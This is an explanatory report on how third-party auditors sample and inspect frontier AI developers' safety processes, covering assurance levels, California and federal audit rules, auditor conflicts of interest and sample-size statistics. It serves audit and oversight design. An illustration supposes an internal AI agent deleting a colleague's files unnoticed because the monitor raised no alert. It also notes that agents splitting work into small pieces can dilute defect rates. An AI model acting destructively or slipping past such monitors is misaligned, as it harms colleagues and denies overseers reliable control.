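# How third-party auditors sample and inspect AI developers' development processes

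## What an audit of an AI developer's process is, and who requires one

A process audit of an AI developer is an independent check of whether the company's safety and security practices exist and whether its staff follow them. The developers in question, known as frontier developers, are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies write their own safety rules. A rule might require a named executive to read the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and sign an approval before any model reaches customers. Even if the company publishes the rule, outsiders cannot see whether the executive signed, or whether the approval came before the tests had finished. A process auditor gets access to internal records to check.

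In a model evaluation, by contrast, testers give one model questions and tasks and measure what it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how auditing should develop, gives example conclusions for both kinds of work. An evaluator might report that three weeks of testing through a system's API (the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model) found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A process auditor might report that, for a particular deployment, the company followed its release gate, a point at which work may continue only after a recorded approval.

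A developer can carry out every step of its process on time and still release a dangerous model because its tests were bad, or skip its tests and release a harmless model by luck. A clean process audit is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, unless there is a separate reason to think the process is good. But it does provide information about models that no outsider has tested. Brundage and colleagues point out that all but the youngest companies have many models at once, including unfinished ones, versions built for a single customer and versions that only employees use. Outside testers will not get to all of these, but one release procedure may govern most of them.

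Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for both activities together when the auditor is a third party with deep access to non-public information. They see it as a complement to a company's internal safety work and to regulation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large developers set up, also sees outside assessment as a complement to internal processes.

### What the auditor looks at, and why only some of it

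Most of the evidence is in the company's records. Approvals show who allowed a training run or a release, and when. Evaluation records show which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, and with what result. Training logs show what a run did and how much computing power it used. Code changes show when someone altered a safeguard and who reviewed the alteration, and incident reports show what went wrong and how the company reacted. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview safety, security, policy and product staff to learn how people make decisions in practice.

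Much of an auditor's work is slow cross-checking, because a single record is rarely enough to establish what happened. For example, an auditor may find that an approval is dated 3 March but the evaluation it relies on ended on 5 March. Or an engineer may mention in an interview that her team usually fills in the release checklist after the release, which makes a complete set of checklists weaker evidence that the team did the checks beforehand.

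Auditors sample mainly because inspecting each item is slow. A large developer may make thousands of code changes in a quarter, and its AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) can produce more logs than any team could read. Each item takes the auditor's time and usually some of the company's, and each additional document an outsider sees increases the risk of a leak. Software can check some things for every item, such as whether each release has an approval on file, but someone who understands the tests still has to judge whether the approver had adequate grounds.

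The following terms come from statistics and financial auditing. The *population* is all the items of one kind that the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all code changes to safety systems in a quarter. The *sample* is the part the auditor examines. A *defect* is a sampled item in which a required safety step was missing, late, wrong or unsupported by evidence.

Suppose a developer made 2,000 such changes in the quarter and the auditor picks 30 at random. If one change in ten skipped the required review, the sample will very probably include at least one of them, but if only two of the 2,000 did, it will very probably include neither. A sample of this size is therefore useful for finding common lapses but not rare ones. To find a rare but serious event, such as someone switching off a safeguard before a dangerous release, the auditor needs another method.

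*Confidence* describes how often the method would give the auditor a wrong answer. An auditor who finds no defects in those 30 changes might report 95 percent confidence that at most one change in ten is defective. She means that if the true rate were higher, she would find no defects in a random sample of 30 less than 5 percent of the time. The other 1,970 changes may still include defects. The claim holds only because she picked the 30 at random from all the changes. If the company had chosen them, she would have learned little about the rest.

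### Four levels of assurance

How much a reader should trust an audit depends on how much the auditor could see and how much the auditor had to rely on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table lists what they expect at each level, and each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | What it can detect | What it takes on trust |
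|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API, with some safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Most of what the company states about itself |
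| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; governance decisions; staff interviews | Months at least | $1 million or more | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked evaluation results; basic security failures | That the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
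| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision; internal safety communications | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs, given adequate tracking of computing power | That the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
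| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware and facilities at short notice; several independently selected audit teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a wholly new evasion technique or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates, and their dates for when each level might be workable are no more certain. In January 2026, they wrote that AAL-1 was already achievable and that they expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, again only with significant investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term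 goal for the most advanced developers.

An AAL-1 audit is mostly a model evaluation with some document review. The auditor's conclusions about the company's procedures apply only to the system examined, and the auditor may not notice if nobody follows a documented procedure. Process auditing properly begins at AAL-2, where the auditor also reads release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations, and compares the results with what staff describe.

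AAL-2 also assumes that the auditor's sample is representative and that the developer's records are honest, and these assumptions need different remedies. If the auditor draws releases at random from a complete list, she can calculate the risk that her sample is unrepresentative. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of dishonest records, because backdated approvals will look fine however many she checks. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-2 will miss long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs and "problems in unsampled systems or processes".

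The AAL framework explicitly lists random sampling of logs as a safeguard against selective disclosure only at its highest levels, alongside compute accounting (tracking where a company's computing power went) and protected channels for whistleblowers. There seems to be little reason to reserve random selection for those levels. Compute accounting is technically difficult, but drawing items at random from a list is easy, and an AAL-2 auditor who lets the company choose the items gives up the easiest available protection against selective disclosure.

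### Who requires or promises an audit

California has done much to regulate auditors but does not yet require developers to hire one. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, neither law makes an audit a condition of doing business in the state, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are mandatory.

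Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California from January 1, 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law, which is close to the definition of a process audit. The auditor's report must include whether the company followed its own internal safety standards and what limitations the audit had. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors who can demonstrate expertise in AI risk, and California calls those who hold it independent verification organizations. The incentive for a developer to use one is legal protection, though how much protection is uncertain. If somebody sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the statutory text quoted by Mondaq.

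Nine days later Newsom brought the timetable forward. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for verification organizations and until December 1, 2027, to carry out the registry provisions. It also directs the agency to report by November 16, 2026, on stronger measures, including a requirement that large developers embed verification organizations in their labs for periodic audits, and independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that frontier companies already have to file.

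The agency delivered that advice on time, and Newsom released it on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, adds that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to models and give regulators their unredacted findings. For now the advice is not binding. Enacting it would give California an audit mandate, but legislators could not introduce bills to do so until they returned on December 7.

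Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's earlier frontier law, SB 53 of 2025, inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain powers to verify their claims. Verification requires competent assessors, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will have to strengthen its supply of them.

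At the federal level, there is an accord and a bill. President Trump signed the one-page White House accord of September 29, 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended, and a board committee that receives the reports. The outside auditor's task amounts to a process audit. But as the National Law Review notes, the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not require anyone to publish the results.

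Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July, with Lori Trahan among the original co-sponsors. The bill would impose duties that vary with the developer's size and include independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An outside organization would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

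One obstacle is section 9(b) of the bill, which would bar states from imposing their own audit obligations on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), though an outline Trahan issued on November 19 would let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1 she was reworking the text, wanted to add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, and might go ahead without Obernolte. The bill had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

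Some developers have also committed voluntarily to independent evaluation. The heads of leading companies did so after AI agents under test attacked business and government websites in 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators are well placed to see how a company works day to day, but they might only test models. The terms of these arrangements will determine whether the evaluators can choose which approval records and logs to inspect.

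The California order sets no sample size and no rule on how much of a company an audit must cover. The report contents that Mondaq lists for AB 1405 include neither. According to the National Law Review, the accord leaves testing methods entirely open. Published accounts of the FRONTIER Act describe the purpose of its audits but don't mention a minimum sample.

Auditors in California could still become subject to a sample-size requirement indirectly. They must register a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of national auditing bodies, and the state has not yet written its criteria for verification organizations. Until a standard or criterion sets a sample size, an auditor could examine five approvals or five hundred and truthfully describe the result as an independent audit.

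### Who pays the auditor

Under most of these arrangements, the developer chooses, hires and pays the auditor. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, has called this a potential conflict of interest. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

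An auditor who wants another contract next year can yield to that pressure in how she samples, without falsifying anything. She can accept a slightly shorter list of systems, agree to leave out one awkward team, or stop at 20 items when she would have learned more from 60. Each choice looks reasonable by itself, and a reader of the final report would struggle to object to it, especially with no required minimum for comparison.

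The usual remedies for conflicts of interest are only partly effective. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, and from assigning anyone who held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. It also forbids an audit where a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity, but it is not obvious how that applies to an ordinary audit fee. Brundage and colleagues want payment never to depend on the result, but concede that this is not enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Other professions limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. A specialist firm could find that limit very hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

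Letting companies choose their auditors has some merit. The National Law Review accepts that a company-selected auditor can carry out a meaningful review, given safeguards on independence and scope. Few people have the technical knowledge to audit AI developers, and many of those who do hold shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar these shareholders from leading an audit but let them contribute if they disclose their holdings. That seems a sensible compromise on staffing, but the company would still pay the auditor. For AAL-3, they require that the money come from a source other than the audited company, and they want progress towards such payment models by the end of 2026. California's November advice goes some way in that direction by proposing that the state be able to revoke the licence of an auditor who lacks independence, but it recommends only that the state consider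 having officials assign auditors.

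## Defining the items to be sampled and what counts as a defect

Before an auditor can work out how many items to examine, she has to decide what an item is and what counts as a defect. Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage severe risks, seldom specify either. They consist mostly of promises about how the company will behave, which can't be randomly sampled, so the auditor has to turn each promise into a yes-or-no question that she can ask about every item on a list.

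*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls this step operationalization and describes three options. The reviewer can grade each commitment as the company wrote it, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation. The reviewer can also rate the maturity of each process on a five-level scale, often with the third level as the target, or check controls, which are the specific policies, procedures and technical measures meant to fulfill the commitment. Controls suit sampling best because the reviewer can give a yes-or-no answer for each one.

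In one mock example, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable) accurate after release, and five controls support it. Two of them recur: a quarterly review of the ways the model could cause harm, and a meeting after each release. The auditor can list the releases and check that a meeting followed each one. There is nothing to sample for the other three, which either exist or don't: two designated monitors, a protocol for escalating incidents, and a system for sorting user feedback.

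Homewood and colleagues suggest that the assessor test a random set of controls for each objective. This saves time, but it samples the controls rather than the occasions when staff should have applied them. An assessor could mark "yes" for post-release meetings based on one well-documented meeting, even if it followed only one release out of twenty.

### Working through one commitment

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its obligations under Californian and EU law. It commits OpenAI to documenting "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Systemic risks here are risks of severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people.

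To define the population, the auditor has to decide what needs a justification. The commitment refers to "the model", but one model can go through several versions and reach employees, selected customers and the public on different dates. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only in some cases to internal ones. A workable population is every decision in the past year to externally deploy a covered model or an updated version of one. Each decision is a sampling unit.

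The evidence for each decision would be a document that

- names the version OpenAI deployed;
- explains why the risks are acceptable in each of the framework's four categories (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control);
- lists conditions that would undermine the explanation;
- has a date no later than the deployment.

A defect is a deployment decision for which any of these is missing.

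Part of this test comes from the auditor, because OpenAI's framework doesn't say when the company must write the justification. It would be strange to accept one written a month after release, but a company facing a bad finding might argue for that. The framework also says that internal advisers and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate", so the auditor can't treat missing expert input as a defect unless OpenAI has recorded when it considers such input appropriate.

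A poor document can also pass this test, since one paragraph per category asserting that the risk is low would be enough. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. An auditor doing a compliance review can still ask for a little more substance. For example, she can ask that the justification cite the test results it relies on, because she can verify a citation without judging the whole argument.

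The auditor should agree on these definitions with the developer before drawing the sample. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, treat it as a precondition of auditing that all parties know the standards, the evidence and the tests. Otherwise each side can pick its preferred reading after seeing the records. Staff who know the test can prepare for it, but they don't need to know which items the auditor will draw. If they write a proper justification for every deployment because any of them might be drawn, the audit has already been useful.

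### Four populations at an invented developer

Deployment decisions are few, and much of what can go wrong happens between them. In one quarter, Corvane, an invented developer whose figures here and later are illustrative, records 8 large training runs, 40 stage-gate approvals, 1,200 safety-relevant changes to training recipes (the data, settings and methods that go into training a model) and 200,000 transcripts of AI agents working inside the company. The table gives one defect for each of these populations.

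| Population | Items (illustration) | Sampling unit | Required step | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 8 | One run, including restarts | The safety team approves a written risk assessment before the run starts and before any restart | A start or restart without an approved assessment |
| Stage-gate approvals | 40 | One approval | The named approver signs after all tests required at that gate have finished | No valid signature, or a signature earlier than the last test result |
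| Changes to training recipes | 1,200 | One change | Someone other than the author reviews the change before a run uses it | No independent review, or a review after first use |
| Transcripts of internal agents | 200,000 | One agent session | A monitoring program scans the session and a person resolves any alert within two days | No scan, or an alert still open after two days |

Real developers describe similar steps. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this, so an auditor could not yet have scored a missing document as a defect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is more definite about two other units. A model needs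 a safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move to external use, and the company monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting acceptance) among its measures for blocking harmful actions.

Corvane's test for transcripts checks the monitoring process, not the agents. There is no defect if an agent tries to delete a colleague's files, the monitor raises an alert, and someone deals with it the same afternoon. More worryingly, there is also no defect if the agent succeeds and the monitor raises no alert, because the scan took place. To learn how often the monitor misses bad behaviour, the auditor needs a separate test with its own definition of a defect.

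### How the choice of unit changes the result

As an illustration, suppose Corvane made 1,200 recipe changes over eight training runs, and nobody reviewed 60 of the changes. If the auditor counts changes, the defect rate is 5 percent. If the auditor counts runs, and calls a run defective when it used any unreviewed change, the rate depends on how the 60 changes were distributed. It is 12.5 percent if they all went into a single run, and 100 percent if every run used at least one. All three rates are correct, and a developer that can choose between them after the fact will prefer 5 percent.

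The best unit to sample is usually the one the required step applies to. Corvane's rule requires a review of each change, so the auditor should count changes, then report separately how many runs the unreviewed changes affected. A stage gate is the right unit for checking whether someone with authority looked at the evidence before work continued. It reveals little about the work that led up to it, and a list of approvals will not include a release that nobody approved.

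Pull requests are convenient because a company's code-hosting software already lists them, but they match configuration changes imperfectly. One pull request may alter ten training settings, while an engineer who overrides a setting when launching a run may create no pull request at all. The number of pull requests also depends on how people divide their work. If Corvane's staff split each of the 1,140 reviewed changes into two, the total would rise to 2,340 and the rate of unreviewed changes would fall from 5 to about 2.6 percent (again an illustration), even though the same 60 changes went unreviewed. AI agents that submit their work in many small pieces will have the same effect, even if nobody intends it.

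In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a unit that avoids the problem, which they call a *contribution*. A contribution is any meaningful piece of research and development that changes what the organization makes or believes, and for which a particular person or team is accountable. Examples include a completed experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. A contribution is defined by its purpose and effect, regardless of its size or how people or AI systems produced it. It may include hundreds of commits (saved changes to code) or the work of hundreds of agents running at once. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.

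This suits their purpose, which is to find out by interview whether the responsible people understand what they have built, because someone could explain each of 300 commits without knowing what the commits do together. It also suits other questions about a whole piece of work, such as whether anyone assessed its effect on safety.

Contributions are hard to sample because no database lists them. Bodkin and colleagues have auditors follow development and identify candidates, so somebody must judge where one contribution ends and another begins. An auditor can't draw contributions at random until she has a list of them. She could instead draw a commit at random and examine the contribution it belongs to, but then a contribution with 300 commits is 300 times as likely to come up on each draw as one with a single commit. That may be useful if large contributions matter more, but it will distort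 an estimate of how many contributions are defective unless she corrects for it.

Auditors also have to decide how to group transcripts into sessions. An agent may hand parts of its task to fifty others, each with its own log, and the auditor could count this as one session or fifty-one. If a faulty setting turned off monitoring for the whole task, she would count one defect if she treated the task as a single session, and fifty-one if she treated each log as its own session.

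The definitions also need to last if the auditor wants to compare one quarter with the next. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, separate audits of a model's behaviour, of the technical systems around it (such as logging and access controls) and of governance (such as release gates). They expect findings about model behaviour to go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. So Corvane's auditor can probably keep her definition of a defective approval longer than any definition that depends on what current models can do.

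### Defects of design, operation and documentation

A step can fail because the company designed it badly, because someone didn't carry it out, or because no record shows whether anyone did. The auditor should note which reason applies, since the remedies differ.

A design defect is a flaw in the procedure itself. If Corvane's release checklist leaves out tests for loss of control, staff can follow it perfectly 40 times and the approvals will still not screen for that risk. The auditor finds this flaw by reading the checklist, and sampling adds nothing. It is clearer to report the flaw separately from the defect rate, because she could count it as either 40 defective approvals or one defective checklist. Design deserves particular attention where the company has written its own controls. Homewood and colleagues would let the developer, or a firm it hires, identify existing controls or design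 new ones, and a developer has an obvious reason to pick controls it already meets. For example, Corvane could satisfy a rule requiring two safety-case monitors by naming two people who never look at the safety case.

An operating defect is a failure to follow a sound procedure, such as signing an approval too early. Sampling is best at finding these defects because they vary from item to item.

Documentation defects cause more argument. The developer will often say that the review took place but someone forgot to log it, which may well be true. But if the auditor accepts that explanation without evidence, a missing record has no consequences for the company, and people who skipped the review can give the same explanation. Benbouzid and colleagues include insufficient documentation among the discrepancies that compliance tests should catch. Bodkin and colleagues have auditors note missing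 documents they would expect to exist and weigh the absence as evidence. A reasonable rule for Corvane is to count an undocumented review as a documentation defect, and to reclassify it if messages or system logs from the time show what happened.

### Severity, and why one pooled rate misleads

Some defects barely matter. If the right executive approved a release after all the tests but typed the wrong document number on the form, the form just needs to be corrected. Approving a release before the tests for dangerous capabilities have finished is a serious defect, because the gate exists to prevent that.

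Corvane's auditor could use three grades. A *critical* defect could have let a dangerous model, run or change go ahead without the check meant to stop it. A *major* defect weakened the check without removing it, as when the reviewer saw only half of a change. A *minor* defect had no bearing on the decision. The grade should depend on which step failed, not on the outcome, because releasing a model without its safety tests is just as serious a lapse if the model proves harmless. Defects of the same type can also have different grades. A missing record, for example, can be critical if it would have been the only evidence that a dangerous-capability test took place.

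Adding the grades together can hide what matters most. Suppose that in the first quarter 48 of Corvane's 1,200 recipe changes have minor defects and none has a critical one. In the next quarter, also with 1,200 changes, 12 have minor defects, and in another 12 an engineer removed a safety filter from the training data without review. The pooled rate falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, and a chart of it would show an improving process. (These figures are illustrations.)

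Pooling across populations is worse, because nearly all of Corvane's 201,248 items are transcripts. As another illustration, if all 8 training runs and all 40 approvals were defective and nothing else was, the combined defect rate would be about 0.02 percent.

Bodkin and colleagues grade understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and a single critical gap in knowledge results in a failure, however good the other answers were. They also describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to track defect rates, and the time it takes to discover defects, separately for each level of severity. For Corvane, this means a separate defect rate and tolerable rate for each grade. The company might accept minor defects in 5 percent of recipe changes, but it would be hard to defend a similar allowance for critical ones. The auditor should set the grades before she sees any items, because once a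 particular defect has been found, the developer has an incentive to argue that it was minor.

### Commitments too vague to test

Some commitments are too vague to test. OpenAI states that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" when it assesses risk, so it would comply even if it consulted none. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of such commitments can turn into box-ticking because the wording allows such a wide range of conduct. They recommend replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. For instance, OpenAI could promise to get a written opinion from an outside expert whenever a model reaches a new risk tier. The auditor would then list the models that had reached a new tier and look for an opinion on each.

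A single sentence can also combine precise and vague wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks that "significantly exceed" those of the models it has already analysed publicly. An auditor can count the 30 days, but they start only when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy sets no time limit for doing so. Publication on day 29 would meet the deadline even if a worrying test result had been available for three months. The auditor could at least report how much time passed between that result and the determination.

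Elsewhere in the policy, vague commitments often appear beside testable ones. For example, Anthropic promises to investigate staff reports of noncompliance "promptly", which is open to interpretation, but it also promises to document each report and its findings, which an auditor can check. The policy's safety roadmap contains public goals for improving the company's protections. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, Anthropic does not present these goals as hard commitments, so a missed goal is not a defect. But the policy says that Anthropic's periodic risk reports will address missed goals, so a report that left one out would be defective.

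Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests or protections future models will need, so its recommendations for the industry ask developers for a "strong argument" that particular risks are under control. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Leaving the content of the argument open seems defensible, since a rigid list of tests could soon be out of date, and Homewood and colleagues accept that overly rigid controls can make it harder to respond to new risks. But uncertainty about future models doesn't justify being vague about who writes the argument, who has to approve it and by what date. An auditor can check all of those without judging whether the argument is strong.

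Where nothing testable remains, the auditor should report that she could not determine compliance, an option that Homewood and colleagues allow for. She should name the commitments that need clearer wording and not count them as passed. If, for example, Corvane's framework contained 50 commitments and she could test only 20, a finding of "no defects found" would apply only to those 20.

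## Calculating how many items to examine

Corvane's auditor now has lists of items and a definition of a defect for each. The number of items she should draw depends mainly on how rare a defect she wants to be able to find and how much risk of missing it she will accept. The length of the list matters less, unless the list is short.

### The zero-defect rule

If a proportion *p* of a large population is defective, a random item is free of defects with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random items are all free of defects with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if 10 percent of code changes skipped review, an auditor who examines one random change has a 90 percent chance of finding no skipped review. That chance falls to 81 percent with two changes and about 4 percent with 30.

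The detection probability, *C*, is the chance that the sample includes at least one defect. To reach it, the auditor needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For a 95 percent chance of finding a defect that affects 5 percent of items, ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) is 58.4, so she needs 59 items.

| Defect rate | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
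|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95 percent confidence, the number of items to examine is approximately 3 divided by the defect rate, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. A defect that is ten times rarer therefore requires about ten times as many items, whereas raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent requires only about 50 percent more.

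Bodkin and colleagues publish the same figures for defect rates of 5, 10 and 25 percent and detection probabilities of 50, 90 and 99 percent. They use these figures to plan comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an auditor. If 25 percent of contributions would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random every three months gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. A failure then leads to closer scrutiny.

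The same 17 audits are much less likely to find a failure when failures are rarer. The chance of seeing at least one is 83 percent if 10 percent of contributions would fail, 58 percent if 5 percent would, and 16 percent if 1 percent would. A 25 percent failure rate is a defensible target for Bodkin and colleagues because they are mainly worried about a systematic loss of understanding. It would be a poor basis for claiming to catch occasional lapses, and they accept that auditors need warning signs to find problems early when failure rates are lower.

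After four quarters the auditor has examined 68 contributions, which gives a 97 percent chance of finding a failure at a 5 percent failure rate, but only about 50 percent at a 1 percent rate. But that takes a year, and the research teams may have changed their methods in the meantime. The calculation also applies only to randomly chosen audits, and Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose many of theirs for other reasons. If only 5 of a quarter's 17 were random, the chance of finding a failure among those 5 would be 76 percent at a 25 percent failure rate. The other 12 might well include more failures than 12 random ones would, but the formula can't be used to estimate how many more.

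A sample large enough to rule out one defect rate can also be too small to rule out a lower one. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, applies the zero-defect rule to repeated runs of an agent, with recovery of a particular result in place of a defect. Ruling out a 5 percent recovery rate at 99 percent confidence takes 90 runs, and the protocol's audits used 96. If the true rate were 1 percent, 96 runs would still have a 38 percent chance of showing no recoveries.

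### Short lists need nearly a full count

The formula treats the defect rate as constant across draws. This is accurate enough for Corvane's 200,000 agent transcripts, because removing 59 of them barely changes the defect rate among the rest. It doesn't work for the 40 stage-gate approvals, because at a 5 percent defect rate the formula gives a sample of 59, which is more than the total number of approvals.

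For a short list, the auditor should calculate the exact probability of finding at least one defect. She misses every defect only if all the defective items are among those she leaves unexamined. Suppose 2 of the 40 approvals are defective and she examines 31, leaving 9. The first defective approval is among those 9 with probability 9/40. If it is, the second is among the other 8 with probability 8/39. Her chance of missing both is 9/40 × 8/39, or 4.6 percent, so her detection probability is 95.4 percent. If she examines 30, the chance of missing both rises to 10/40 × 9/39, or 5.8 percent, so 31 is the smallest sample that gives her a detection probability of at least 95 percent.

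In general, if *D* of *N* items are defective and the auditor examines *n* of them, the probability of missing every defect is

(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)

with one fraction for each defective item. If there is only one defective item, a single fraction remains and the detection probability is just the share of the list that she examines. Seven of Corvane's eight large training runs give her an 87.5 percent chance of finding one bad run, so she has to examine all eight to reach 95 percent.

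The next table gives the exact sample sizes for a 95 percent chance of detection at Corvane, an illustrative example. A dash means the rate would amount to less than one item.

| Population | 10% defective | 5% defective | 1% defective | One defective item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 large training runs | – | – | – | 8 |
| 40 stage-gate approvals | 21 | 31 | – | 38 |
| 1,200 recipe changes | 29 | 57 | 264 | 1,140 |
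| 200,000 transcripts | 29 | 59 | 298 | 190,000 |

At a 5 percent rate, a list of 200,000 items requires a sample only two items larger than a list of 1,200 does. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (Müller, 2019) explains why shorter lists need slightly smaller samples. When an inspector draws a good item and sets it aside, the defective items make up a larger share of what remains, so the next draw is more likely to find one. On a long list this change is too small to matter, so *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), told financial auditors that they could generally treat any population over 5,000 as infinite. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) cites a rule of thumb that the simple formula is acceptable when the sample is less than a tenth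 of the list. Past that point, the formula can give a sample much larger than necessary.

The last column of the table shows that if an engineer removed a safety filter without review just once, the auditor would have to read 1,140 of the 1,200 changes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Testing minor defects against a tolerable rate of 5 percent takes only 57 changes, but for critical defects, where even one might be too many, a random sample of practical size can't give much assurance.

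Corvane's auditor should examine all eight runs and all 40 approvals, since stopping at 38 approvals would save her little work. She can then sample the changes and transcripts.

### Allowing for a few defects

So far the auditor has passed a process only if the sample contains no defects. This keeps the sample small, but it can fail an acceptable process. If 1 percent of Corvane's recipe changes are defective, well within a tolerable rate of 5 percent, a random sample of 59 will still include at least one defect about 45 percent of the time, and Corvane will fail the audit.

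The remedy is to draw more items and allow some defects among them. In what quality engineers call an acceptance plan, the auditor examines *n* items and passes the process if no more than *c* are defective. With a tolerable rate of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence, she needs 59 items if she allows no defects and 93 if she allows one. If 5 percent of items are defective, the probability of finding no defects in 93 items is 0.85 percent and the probability of finding exactly one is 4.15 percent, for a total just under 5 percent. With 92 items the total would be 5.2 percent, which is too high for 95 percent confidence.

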